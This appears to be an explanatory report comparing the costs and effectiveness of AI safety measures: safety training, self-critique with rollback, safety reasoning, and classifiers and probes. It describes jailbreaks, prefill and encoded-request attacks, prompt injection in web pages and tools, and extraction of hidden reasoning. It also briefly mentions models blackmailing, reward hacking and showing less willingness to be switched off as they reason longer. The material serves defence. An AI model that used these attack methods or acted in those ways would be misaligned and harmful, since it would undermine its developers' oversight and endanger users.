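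Some checks also have a setup cost, as when Airbnb had to train its small classifier before using it. If that cost is $S$, the break-even point becomes $(F-S)/c$. If $S$ exceeds the training cost $F$, the check is always the more expensive option. Other methods, such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, have both training and runtime costs. OpenAI trains a model to reason about written safety rules, and the model then uses extra tokens for that reasoning whenever it answers.

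Automation may greatly reduce the fixed cost. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would fix ten known failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours at about $4 an hour each, so the agents cost at most about $960. They tried roughly 150 methods, each of which trained the model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip. If a chip costs $4 an hour, training adds about $300, for a total of $1,260. Critique and revision would cost the same amount after only 42,000 requests.

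The agents developed their methods on small models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For all ten failures, the best methods improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a larger trial, twelve agents worked for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures together. At the same hourly rate, those agents would have cost about $8,000. The method requires several good tests for the failure, because agents that optimised for a single test found fixes that did not carry over.

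### When training and checking prevent different harms

The break-even sum applies only when the training and the check prevent the same harm, and often they do not. Training on the advice dataset taught Claude not to blackmail people on its own initiative, while a classifier that screens for weapons instructions guards against people misusing the model. A developer worried about both harms cannot just choose the cheaper method. Kutasov and colleagues also do not expect their methods to stop reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score in training without doing the task properly.

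Even when the target is the same, a developer that has already trained its model should judge a check by what it adds. Let $h$ be the share of requests that would end in a harmful answer without safety training, $a$ the share of those that training prevents, and $r$ the check's recall on the rest. The cost of each additional harmful answer prevented is then

$$\frac{c}{h\,(1-a)\,r}$$

Suppose one request in 10,000 would end in a harmful answer, and a check that costs $0.0002 per request catches 80% of these answers. On an untrained model, preventing one harmful answer costs $2.50. If training has already removed 80% of the harmful answers, the same check has fewer left to catch, and preventing one costs $12.50.

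In practice the cost per prevented answer may rise further, because some of the cases that got past the training will get past the check for the same reason. If recall on the remaining cases is only 20%, each prevented answer costs $50. That is still well worth paying to prevent an answer that would have helped someone build a weapon, but it is poor value for one that would only have been rude. The developer has to measure recall on the trained model's own failures to find the true figure, rather than rely on a vendor's figure for a general set of harmful texts.

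Attackers change $a$ as well. A model might refuse nearly every plain request for help with a crime and still comply with a well-designed jailbreak. In one Anthropic test, an earlier Claude model with no classifier protecting it complied with most of the jailbreaks. After training, a check may therefore have almost nothing to catch with ordinary users but still have to stop most of the attempts by determined attackers.

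### Time, side effects and quick repairs

The sum also omits the effect on the model's other abilities. Training changes weights that the model uses for everything, so a fix for deception might make it worse at arithmetic. In the experiments with automated researchers, a separate program tested every retrained model on general knowledge, maths and following instructions. It rejected any method that clearly lowered one of the three results, however much safer the model had become, and some of the methods that experienced researchers proposed failed this test. A check that only blocks or reports doesn't change the answers it passes, although it can still block harmless ones by mistake.

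Retraining also takes time, because the developer has to diagnose the failure, write new data, train the model, test it again and release it. With the method of Chittepu and colleagues, a developer that wants a stricter limit on harm only has to calculate a new $\lambda$, and adding SafeEnd's example to every prompt requires no training.

The difference matters most when a new jailbreak starts to spread. If it produces 100 harmful answers a day, a developer that needs 60 days to release a retrained model will allow 6,000 of them. A new rule that blocks the attack after one day would limit the total to about 100, unless attackers find a way around it. Checking a million requests a day for the other 59 days would cost about $12,000 at $0.0002 a request, but nearly $1.2 million at $0.02.

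## Having the model criticise and revise its own answer

Three designs from 2025 try to make critique and revision more effective or reduce the compute and time they take. MetaSC improves the instruction behind the critique, Progressive Self-Reflection replaces the written critique with a one-word judgement, and CARE has the model criticise itself only after a separate guard has flagged its text. All three depend to some extent on a model's ability to detect problems in its own writing, which is unreliable for reasoning errors but better for openly harmful text.

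### Rewriting the rule behind the critique

People wrote the critique principles for Constitutional AI in advance, but in *MetaSC* (Gallego, 2025) a language model rewrites the principle while the system is running. The protected model answers a request, criticises its answer against a one-sentence principle and revises it. A second model, the meta-critic, then reads the whole exchange and writes a more thorough principle for the next request. The first principle was only "safety and harmless". After one request it had become a full sentence about protecting people from harm and discouraging illegal activities, and later requests changed it much less.

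Gallego tested six models on 52 role-play jailbreaks and used a separate classifier to judge the answers. Mistral-7B answered safely 4% of the time when its system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told it to be harmless. Ordinary critique and revision raised this to 35%, and MetaSC to 88%. Stronger models had less room to improve. Hermes 3, with 405 billion parameters, went from 81% to 97% with ordinary critique and to 100% with MetaSC, though the difference between the two methods is only one or two answers out of 52.

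Gallego did not measure the added compute or latency, but a new one-sentence rule adds little to a loop that already generates hundreds of tokens. On five of the six models, a rule frozen after ten requests did almost as well as one that kept changing, so a developer could produce the rule before release and run only the ordinary loop afterwards.

The loop itself may not be necessary. Gallego compared MetaSC, which had a rule that a model had refined many times, with a system prompt of one fixed sentence, and did not test the refined rule as a system prompt. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this kind of comparison can mislead. In an earlier experiment, self-correction had seemed to help a model write text that used every concept on a list, but the original instruction had not clearly said to use them all. When Huang and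 colleagues added that, the first draft covered 82% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered the figure to 75%. A developer should try a better system prompt first, because the model only has to read it.

MetaSC's rule also tends to become stricter, because the meta-critic's instructions always state that the last critique was insufficient, even if it was fine. The jailbreak test included no harmless requests, so it couldn't show whether the model had become too cautious.

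### Pausing to ask whether the text is harmful

Progressive Self-Reflection checks the answer while the model is still writing it. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) tests a version that pauses after every 32 tokens and adds the words "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful." The system then compares how likely the model is to continue with "harmless" or with "harmful", without having it write a reply. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the system removes the added words and the model continues its answer. Otherwise, the system returns to the last point that passed a check, and either the model writes a new continuation or the system substitutes a safe reply.

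The paper's main results are for HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests in which the attacker also writes the first words of a compliant answer. The table gives the share of these attacks that succeeded. The first model is a base model, which has only been pretrained.

| Model | No check | One check | Checks until the answer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 89.4% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.5% | 11.1% | 5.9% |
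| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.4% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 34.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 37.9% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

A single check after 32 tokens produced most of the benefit, probably because the harmful text appears at the start. The instruction-trained models' scores on summaries, maths and general knowledge hardly changed.

Some disguised requests were much harder to stop. One attack, CodeChameleon, turns the request into an encrypted programming task. Checking until the end of the answer cut its success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 96% to 61%. Attacks that present the request as a word game still worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 85% of the time. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can catch only what the model itself recognises as harmful. An outside check can catch more. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a small classifier called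 PromptGuard blocked every CodeChameleon attack, while 31% got past self-reflection.

The overhead depends on where the question goes. In the running example, a 500-token answer has 15 pauses. If the question follows the answer and the system keeps the KV cache, each pause adds about 15 tokens, for a total overhead of 11%. In the paper's formula, the partial answer sits inside the question, so the model rereads it at each pause, which adds about 4,100 tokens in total, an overhead of roughly 200%. In either case, the user waits much less than for a written critique, because the model is only reading.

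To avoid unnecessary pauses, the researchers trained a small neural network to set the number of checks. Its inputs are the protected model's activations for the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer. To create its training data, they ran the full procedure on harmful and harmless prompts and recorded how many checks it took to flag each harmful one. The target for harmless prompts was zero.

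They then measured how long the models took to summarise harmless conversations, and how often attacks that supplied the first ten tokens of the answer succeeded. With the predictor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took about 4,000 seconds to summarise the conversations, and 8% of attacks succeeded. With one fixed check on every answer, it took 4,822 seconds, and 10% succeeded. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the predictor cut the time by about a third compared with two fixed checks, at a similar level of safety. But because the predictor acts as the first stage of a cascade, it may schedule no checks at all if it mistakes an attack for a harmless request.

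### Holding back the last few words

Backtracking is of little use if the user has already read the harmful words. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with a buffer that delays what the user sees by 40 tokens. Every 20 tokens, a separate guard classifier checks the request and the answer so far.

If the guard flags the text, the system deletes the 40 hidden tokens and restores the KV cache to its earlier state. It then gives the protected model the request and the deleted text, and asks for a brief self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The criticism replaces the deleted text, and the model continues from there. The user therefore sees the answer break off, followed by an apology and a change of direction. The system tries this up to five times. If the guard flags every attempt, the system lets the answer continue anyway, although Hu and colleagues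 suggest that a future version could refuse instead.

CARE was tested with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a set of questions for testing safety. Without intervention, 12.3% of the answers were harmful. The table compares self-criticism with trying again and with contrastive decoding, which steers the model away from words that a deliberately unsafe model would choose. Quality is how often a judge preferred the answer to one from GPT-4o.

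| Method | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back and try again | 10.1% | 58.3 | 66 |
| Roll back and self-criticise | 4.5% | 56.0 | 57 |
| Roll back and steer | 4.6% | 49.6 | 58 |
| Steer every answer throughout | 6.6% | almost 0 | – |

Trying again helped little, but self-criticism more than halved the remaining harm and lowered quality only slightly. Steering every answer ruined the harmless ones too. The average wait is 57 tokens, made up of the initial 40 plus about 17 for rollbacks. At the running example's 50 tokens a second, that is 1.1 seconds, whereas the first word takes 14 seconds to appear with critique and revision.

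A longer buffer improved safety more than extra attempts did. With an average wait of about 120 tokens, or 2.4 seconds, it reduced harmful answers to around 1%, whereas extra attempts with a short buffer stopped reducing them at about 4.5%. Quality declined gradually with both.

These safety figures are probably too favourable, because the same guard model triggered the rollbacks and scored the results. Any harmful answer it missed went through and counted as safe. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also worked on CARE, avoided this problem in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* by using different models as judges. They tested CARE on Qwen3-4B with jailbreak prompts. Under the stricter judge, the share of safe answers rose from 48% to 86% without reasoning and from 44% to 72% when the model reasoned before answering. The average waits were 70 and 101 tokens respectively.

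The improvement therefore also appears with other judges, but many harmful answers still got through. Zhao and colleagues also gave the same model safety training, after which it answered safely on the same test 87% of the time without reasoning and 83% with it. Training was at least as effective as CARE and needed no guard or buffer once the model was in use.

### Why rolling back costs less than revising everything

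Critique and revision pays for a second answer before anyone knows whether the first one needs changing. With rollback, the model writes extra text only after a flag, and it keeps the part of the answer that has already passed. If a share $p$ of answers is flagged, each flagged answer needs $k$ attempts on average, and the buffer holds $b$ tokens, the average number of extra tokens written per request is

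$$p\,k\,b$$

If 5% of answers are flagged and each needs two attempts with a 40-token buffer, this averages 4 tokens per answer, compared with 700 for critique and revision. Even a flagged passage that uses all five attempts needs 200 tokens, which take 4 seconds to write.

The detector still has to examine every answer, and the compute this takes can cancel the saving. In the running example, a guard with 5 billion parameters adds 5% to the compute if it reads each token once. If it rereads everything from the beginning every 20 tokens, it reads 44,000 tokens and adds 110%, compared with 40% for critique and revision when the cache is kept. CARE's original guard had 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model it protected. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a guard that scores each new token without rereading the earlier ones.

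With rollback, the model also never reconsiders a harmful passage that the detector misses, whereas a full critique might still find the problem.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Most research on self-revision uses maths and reasoning tasks, where it is easy to tell whether a revision helped. In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers without any outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions fell from 76% to 38% after one round. Some earlier studies reported improvements, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which a live system cannot do.

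*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued, by contrast, that self-correction works if the temperature is zero, so that the model always chooses the most likely next word, and if the prompt does not suggest that the answer is right or wrong. These conditions can't fully explain the disagreement, because Huang and colleagues had already tried zero temperature and a neutral prompt on Llama 2, and its maths accuracy still dropped from 62% to 43.5%.

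One possible explanation is that models treat their own text differently from other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. If $a_{\text{own}}$ and $a_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer, the "blind spot" is

$$1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}$$

The models often knew how to correct an error but did not do so when it appeared in their own answer. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning, and it was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because ordinary example conversations rarely show an assistant noticing its own mistake. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind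 spot by 76%.

CARE's apology may work in a similar way. Inserting only the opening phrase, without asking the model to reflect, reduced harmful answers from 10.1% to 6.1%. In the full method, opening with "...wait..." worked as well as the apology.

But Tsui had planted most of the errors. The models caught only 4 to 11% of their own errors when these were presented as the user's. Many of the rest may be errors that the models lacked the knowledge to recognise, and changing the prompt will not fix those.

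### When revision does more harm than good

Even a model that finds many of its mistakes can lose accuracy if it also changes correct answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both effects in 29 open models. Suppose a model's first answers are correct with probability $A$, revision repairs a share $R$ of the wrong ones, and it spoils a share $H$ of the correct ones. The change in accuracy is then

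$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH$$

On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones. But 89% of its first answers were correct, so it corrected 122 answers and got 159 newly wrong, and its accuracy fell by about one point. At the same rates, a model that started at 60% accuracy would gain about 11 points.

Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Some gains were large, such as Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5 points on maths, although revision also made wrong 19% of the answers that model had originally got right. On the reading questions, Zhang also tried five different revision instructions. All five lowered average accuracy across the 11 models tested, and those that pushed harder for a change lowered it more.

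Zhang then trained classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to revise it. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% with no revision, 72% when it revised everything and 86% when it revised selectively. But on a causal reasoning task, Qwen3-Coder gained nearly 28 points from revising everything and none of that gain when the classifier chose what to revise. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. They suggest that selective revision can be more accurate than revising every answer or none, but only if the classifier is good at identifying which answers to revise.

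In newer models, the benefit also depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found the most consistent gains on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% on these and changed none of its correct answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 12.75% of all answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Gemini Pro improved only slightly on most tasks, perhaps because its first answers were already good. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models.

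Openly harmful text is more like the easily verified puzzles. A model can recognise that instructions for building a bomb are dangerous without solving a difficult problem, and Huang and colleagues accepted that models might judge inappropriate content better than their own reasoning. In support of this, Phan and colleagues found that their instruction-trained models clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and that even the base model did so reasonably well. Self-checking becomes much less reliable when an attack hides the harm in code or a word game, because the model must first work out what is hidden.

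Revising for safety also spoils answers in a different way. It will rarely make a harmless answer dangerous, but it may add needless warnings or remove useful details. Suppose one request in 10,000 would get a harmful answer, and a revision loop repairs 80% of those while making 1% of the good answers less useful. In a million requests, it would prevent 80 harmful answers and worsen about 10,000 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm from those 80 answers would have been.

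### From small test models to live services

The experiments with Progressive Self-Reflection and CARE used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but one of MetaSC's models were much smaller than today's leading systems. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold for those systems. But the comparisons with and without a check changed nothing else about the model, so they still show that a model's one-word judgement of its own text can be useful, and that self-criticism after a rollback can work better than another attempt.

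Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, found that methods based only on self-reflection did poorly on models with weak safety training, such as Vicuna. Qwen3 already resisted so many of the attacks that extra protection could add little. But the base Llama model, which also had weak safety training, improved greatly, with its attack success rate on HEx-PHI falling from 89% to under 6%. Such a model may find it easier to choose between two words than to write a sound critique.

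The HEx-PHI figures also apply only when the attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. Tsui notes that most closed models don't allow this. People who run an open model on their own computer can do it, but they can also switch off the check. The result is therefore most relevant to companies that host a model and let customers write the beginning of its answers.

The published tests mostly use existing attacks, not ones designed to get past these particular checks. CARE's wait, measured in tokens, leaves out the time the guard takes, and none of the three papers reports delays on a service with many simultaneous users.

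Training had also taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse almost all of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, so the check could prevent few harmful answers. The model complied 0.83% of the time without Progressive Self-Reflection and 0.51% with it, a difference of about three harmful answers per thousand requests. For undisguised requests to a well-trained model, a developer should expect an improvement closer to this than to the fall from 77% to 6%.

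## Having the model reason about safety before it answers

A reasoning model can consider the rules before it writes any of the answer, so there may be no harmful draft for critique or rollback to repair. In the running example, 300 tokens of reasoning, usually hidden from the user, add 15% to the operations, 1.2 cents to the price and 6 seconds to the wait for the first word. Some users would pay for reasoning anyway because it improves answers to hard questions, so any safety benefit would come at little extra cost to them.

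### Learning the rules by heart

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributed jailbreaks and needless refusals partly to earlier models having to respond instantly and infer the safety rules from large numbers of labelled examples. For its o-series reasoning models, OpenAI instead taught the text of the rules directly and trained the models to reason about it before answering.

OpenAI started with a reasoning model that it had trained only to be helpful, and gave it requests along with the safety rules that applied to them. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each request, and a reward model that was also given the rules filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained. Because the reasoning still referred to the deleted rules, the model had to memorise them. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the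 reward model scored new answers against the rules, which taught the reasoning model to use its reasoning more effectively. Nobody had to label answers by hand at either stage. Kutasov and colleagues later deleted an instruction from their prompts in the same way when they trained Claude not to blackmail.

After this training, the prompt no longer has to include the rules, but the model still has to reason about them on each request. If the relevant rules were 2,000 tokens long, putting them in every prompt would double the compute in the running example. If they were already cached, they would cost only 0.08 cents per request. The 300 tokens of reasoning cost 15 times as much, or 1.2 cents per request, which comes to $12,000 a day for a service with a million daily requests.

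OpenAI illustrates the method with a request, written in a simple cipher, for ways to take payments that the police cannot trace. In its reasoning, the o1 model decoded the request, identified the attempt to trick it, and applied the rule against helping people break the law. It then refused. The one-word self-check in Progressive Self-Reflection is too short for a model to decode a request this way, which may be why encrypted requests so often got past the check.

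In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests that looked risky. But o1 differed from those models in many ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the tokens it generated on each request. Measuring that requires testing the same model with different lengths of reasoning time.

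### OpenAI's test of longer reasoning

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned and how much effort the attacker made, then measured how often the attack succeeded. They did not train the models against these attacks, and in the text experiments they did not warn the models about them. The usual defence, adversarial training, works only if the developer can anticipate the attacks and train on them.

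Most of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text meant to produce a wrong answer, such as 42. Some attackers filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Others used a second language model that learned from its failures and could try up to 25 times. In many of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer.

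The results were similar for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page. When o1 answered questions from web pages with planted instructions, more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. A much stronger attack optimises the numbers that represent words inside the model, which normal customers cannot change. More reasoning helped in nearly all tests of this attack too, but a strong enough version still often worked.

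Reasoning did not help when the rules were unclear. Zaremba and colleagues gave the attacking model a forbidden topic and let it request related information in any way. It succeeded within a few attempts however long the target model reasoned, often by removing any sign of bad intent and asking for general information with both good and bad uses. They attribute this mainly to the automatic grader, which counted some answers as harmful even though OpenAI's rules allowed them. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't be expected to repair a vague one. If they are right, a developer worried about such answers has to rewrite its rules, because more reasoning will not change the outcome.

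Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful attacks at each level, and the researchers then tried each attack at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
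| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but the three levels in between hardly differed from one another. Copied attacks became less effective up to level 3 and barely changed after that. Even at the highest level, the testers found all 20 of the attacks they were looking for. More reasoning would therefore slow down a skilled attacker and might discourage a casual one, but it wouldn't stop someone willing to spend a few hours.

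Even at a high reasoning setting, the model may not reason usefully about a particular request. The researchers found an attack that gets the model to reason less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. The model also sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length. A developer can monitor reasoning length with almost no overhead and flag requests where it is unusually short or long.

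### When longer reasoning doesn't help

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* OpenAI had given little detail about how it lengthened the reasoning, so they used budget forcing, a simple method from other researchers, with budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model stopped reasoning before it had used its budget, the system added "Wait" and made it continue. When the budget ran out, the system made it give a final answer.

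QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions with the largest reasoning budget, compared with 35% with the smallest. It also protected a secret in its prompt 80% of the time, up from 60%. However, longer reasoning made almost no difference on openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

The gains against planted instructions probably depended on the prompt, which told the model not to follow any other instructions in the data. More reasoning gave the model more opportunity to notice and apply that rule. In the running example, however, 16,000 reasoning tokens would increase the number of operations by 800%, add 64 cents to a 3.2-cent exchange, and delay the answer by more than five minutes.

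These results count only the final answer. Wu and colleagues also checked the reasoning itself, as an attacker could if the developer displayed it, and counted a failure whenever it contained the forbidden material. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less safe. On planted instructions, R1-Qwen-14B went from about 90% safe with 100 tokens to less than 20% with 16,000. The researchers explain this with a simple probability argument. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something forbidden, the probability that a text of $L$ tokens reveals it somewhere is at least

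$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, this comes to 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much harmful text in the model's reasoning matters depends on what the attacker wants. Somebody who plants an instruction on a web page wants to change what the model does, and gains little if the model only mentions the instruction while reasoning. But a password or a recipe for a weapon is just as useful to an attacker in the reasoning as in the answer. A developer that shows users the full reasoning therefore has to screen that text too, which adds compute and latency.

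Hiding the reasoning helps, but attackers can sometimes extract it. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Hiding it also gives no protection if the model can use tools while it reasons, because an unsafe action may happen before there is an answer to check. In a small test with simulated tools, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls every time with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000.

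Longer reasoning can also make a model worse at judging what is relevant. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which this happens. In one task, the model had to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a text full of irrelevant maths. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the text contained five distractions and the model set its own reasoning length. Longer reasoning did not cause such a drop on standard maths tests. The result matters for safety because an attacker can easily fill a prompt with distractions.

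The same researchers gave models multiple-choice questions about safety, including whether they would mind being switched off. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and hardly changed for R1. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend in any model. These answers are weak evidence about what a model would do, and Sonnet 4's responses often included doubts about whether the preference it expressed was real. But they are a reason for developers to test a model at the reasoning lengths their users will choose.

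*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. It reports that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that training has already made robust, and proposes that reasoning helps most when the parts of an attack resemble the training data. This complicates the earlier calculation of a check's value after training, because training leaves fewer harmful answers for reasoning to prevent but may also increase the share of them that reasoning can prevent. For a poorly trained model, a little fine-tuning on examples of attacks would be a first step that takes less compute.

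### Reasoning on and off in 2026

The models in those studies are now old, but developers publish newer results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 compares prompt injection results with reasoning on and off. Attackers made many attempts while the model wrote code, operated a computer through its screen, or browsed the web. Gray Swan, an outside company, ran the coding and computer tests, and Anthropic ran the browser test.

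In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 corrected some of the results. Gray Swan had found that its runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had used reasoning because a default setting had changed. The table uses the corrected coding figures for these models and leaves out their computer-use figures. It shows how often attacks succeeded when the separate probes that scan for planted instructions were not in use.

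| Model | Setting | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Coding | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Browser | 0.93% | 1.01% |

For Opus 4.8, reasoning more than halved successful attacks in coding but made them much more common in the browser. Longer reasoning may have given attackers more chances to trigger an action there, as Wu and colleagues found with tools. For the newer models, the differences are small. The corrected Opus 5 coding figures are also hard to interpret, because a safety classifier redirected many of the requests and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of them. None of Sonnet 5's requests were redirected, but its two coding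 figures differ by only about 12 successful attacks in 8,000 attempts, which is too few to show that reasoning made it less safe.

Probes helped much more consistently than reasoning did. With reasoning off, they reduced the success rate of coding attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 4.11%. Reasoning alone reduced it to 7.03%, and using both reduced it to 2.09%. In the browser test, 0.08% of attacks succeeded when probes were combined with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, whether or not the model reasoned. A probe adds almost no compute, so a developer concerned about prompt injection should try one before adding extra reasoning.

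The cards include less data on ordinary harmful requests. Through the developer interface, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 96.34% of them, but this figure combines results with reasoning on and off. In the Claude app, where reasoning is always on, the figure was 98.54%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the app's system prompt, which contains safety instructions. Opus 5 also refused more harmless requests in the app, 0.47% compared with 0.09% through the developer interface.

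Customers can no longer turn off reasoning in the newest Claude models. It is always on in Fable 5.1, and Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Migration* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 returns an error if they try to disable it. They can still influence how much effort the model makes. Reasoning is also less of a burden in Opus 5.5 than in Opus 5, since Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* says that the newer model generates output more than 30% faster and tends to need fewer tokens for the same task.

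Always-on reasoning has not made Opus 5.5 refuse everything it should. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5 in every test, but it refused users' malicious agentic requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

### When the user already wants the reasoning

In OpenAI's experiments, the extra protection came from general reasoning, which the company had introduced to make its models better at hard problems. Suppose a user asks the model in the running example a difficult question that takes 4,000 tokens of reasoning to answer correctly. The exchange costs 19.2 cents, and the user has accepted the price and the wait. Any protection from the reasoning adds no further cost or delay. The table compares this with reasoning that the developer adds for safety.

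| Request | Extra tokens for safety | Extra operations | Extra price | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, with 4,000 reasoning tokens anyway | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| The same question, with a passage about the rules | 200 | 3% | 0.8 cents (4%) | 4 seconds |
| Ordinary question, with a passage about the rules | 200 | 10% | 0.8 cents (25%) | 4 seconds |
| Ordinary question, with long reasoning only for safety | 4,000 | 200% | 16 cents (500%) | 80 seconds |

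At a million requests a day, long reasoning done only for safety would cost $160,000 a day. Within 30 hours, it would cost as much as the $200,000 training effort assumed earlier. Writing eight answers and choosing the best would take longer to reach that total.

The evidence that reasoning improves safety is also weakest for systems where the developer would have to add it. Agents usually reason already because their tasks are difficult. They are also the systems most exposed to prompt injection, and reasoning has often helped against it. Simple chat requests don't need long reasoning, and Wu and colleagues found that it brought almost no gain on openly harmful ones. A short passage of reasoning is easier to justify for chat requests, particularly if it lets the model decode a disguised request.

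Zaremba and colleagues point out that developers can also adjust the amount of reasoning for each request and use more when the stakes are high. If the classifier from the earlier cascade example triggered 4,000 tokens of extra reasoning on 1.79% of requests, the average would be about 72 extra tokens per request, an overhead of 3.6% and about 0.3 cents. But each flagged request, harmless or not, would take another 80 seconds.

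## Screening every exchange with classifiers and probes

Classifiers and probes can screen every exchange with much less compute than critique or added reasoning, because they mostly read existing text instead of making the protected model write more. Anthropic's screening for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons added 23.7% to a model's compute in early 2025. About a year later, a more robust version added about 1%. The largest single reduction came from putting a probe in front of the classifier, so that the classifier read only one exchange in 18.

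### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes guarding a model with two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the model's answer. Either can block the exchange. The "constitution" is a written list of what the model may and may not help with. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. With Claude's help, the researchers used this list to generate a large set of artificial prompts and answers, translated them into other languages, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained both classifiers on the results, along with harmless requests from a contractor. When a new kind of attack appears, they can change the list and generate new training data.

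The researchers tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. But human attackers, unlike a fixed set of prompts, adapt when a classifier blocks them.

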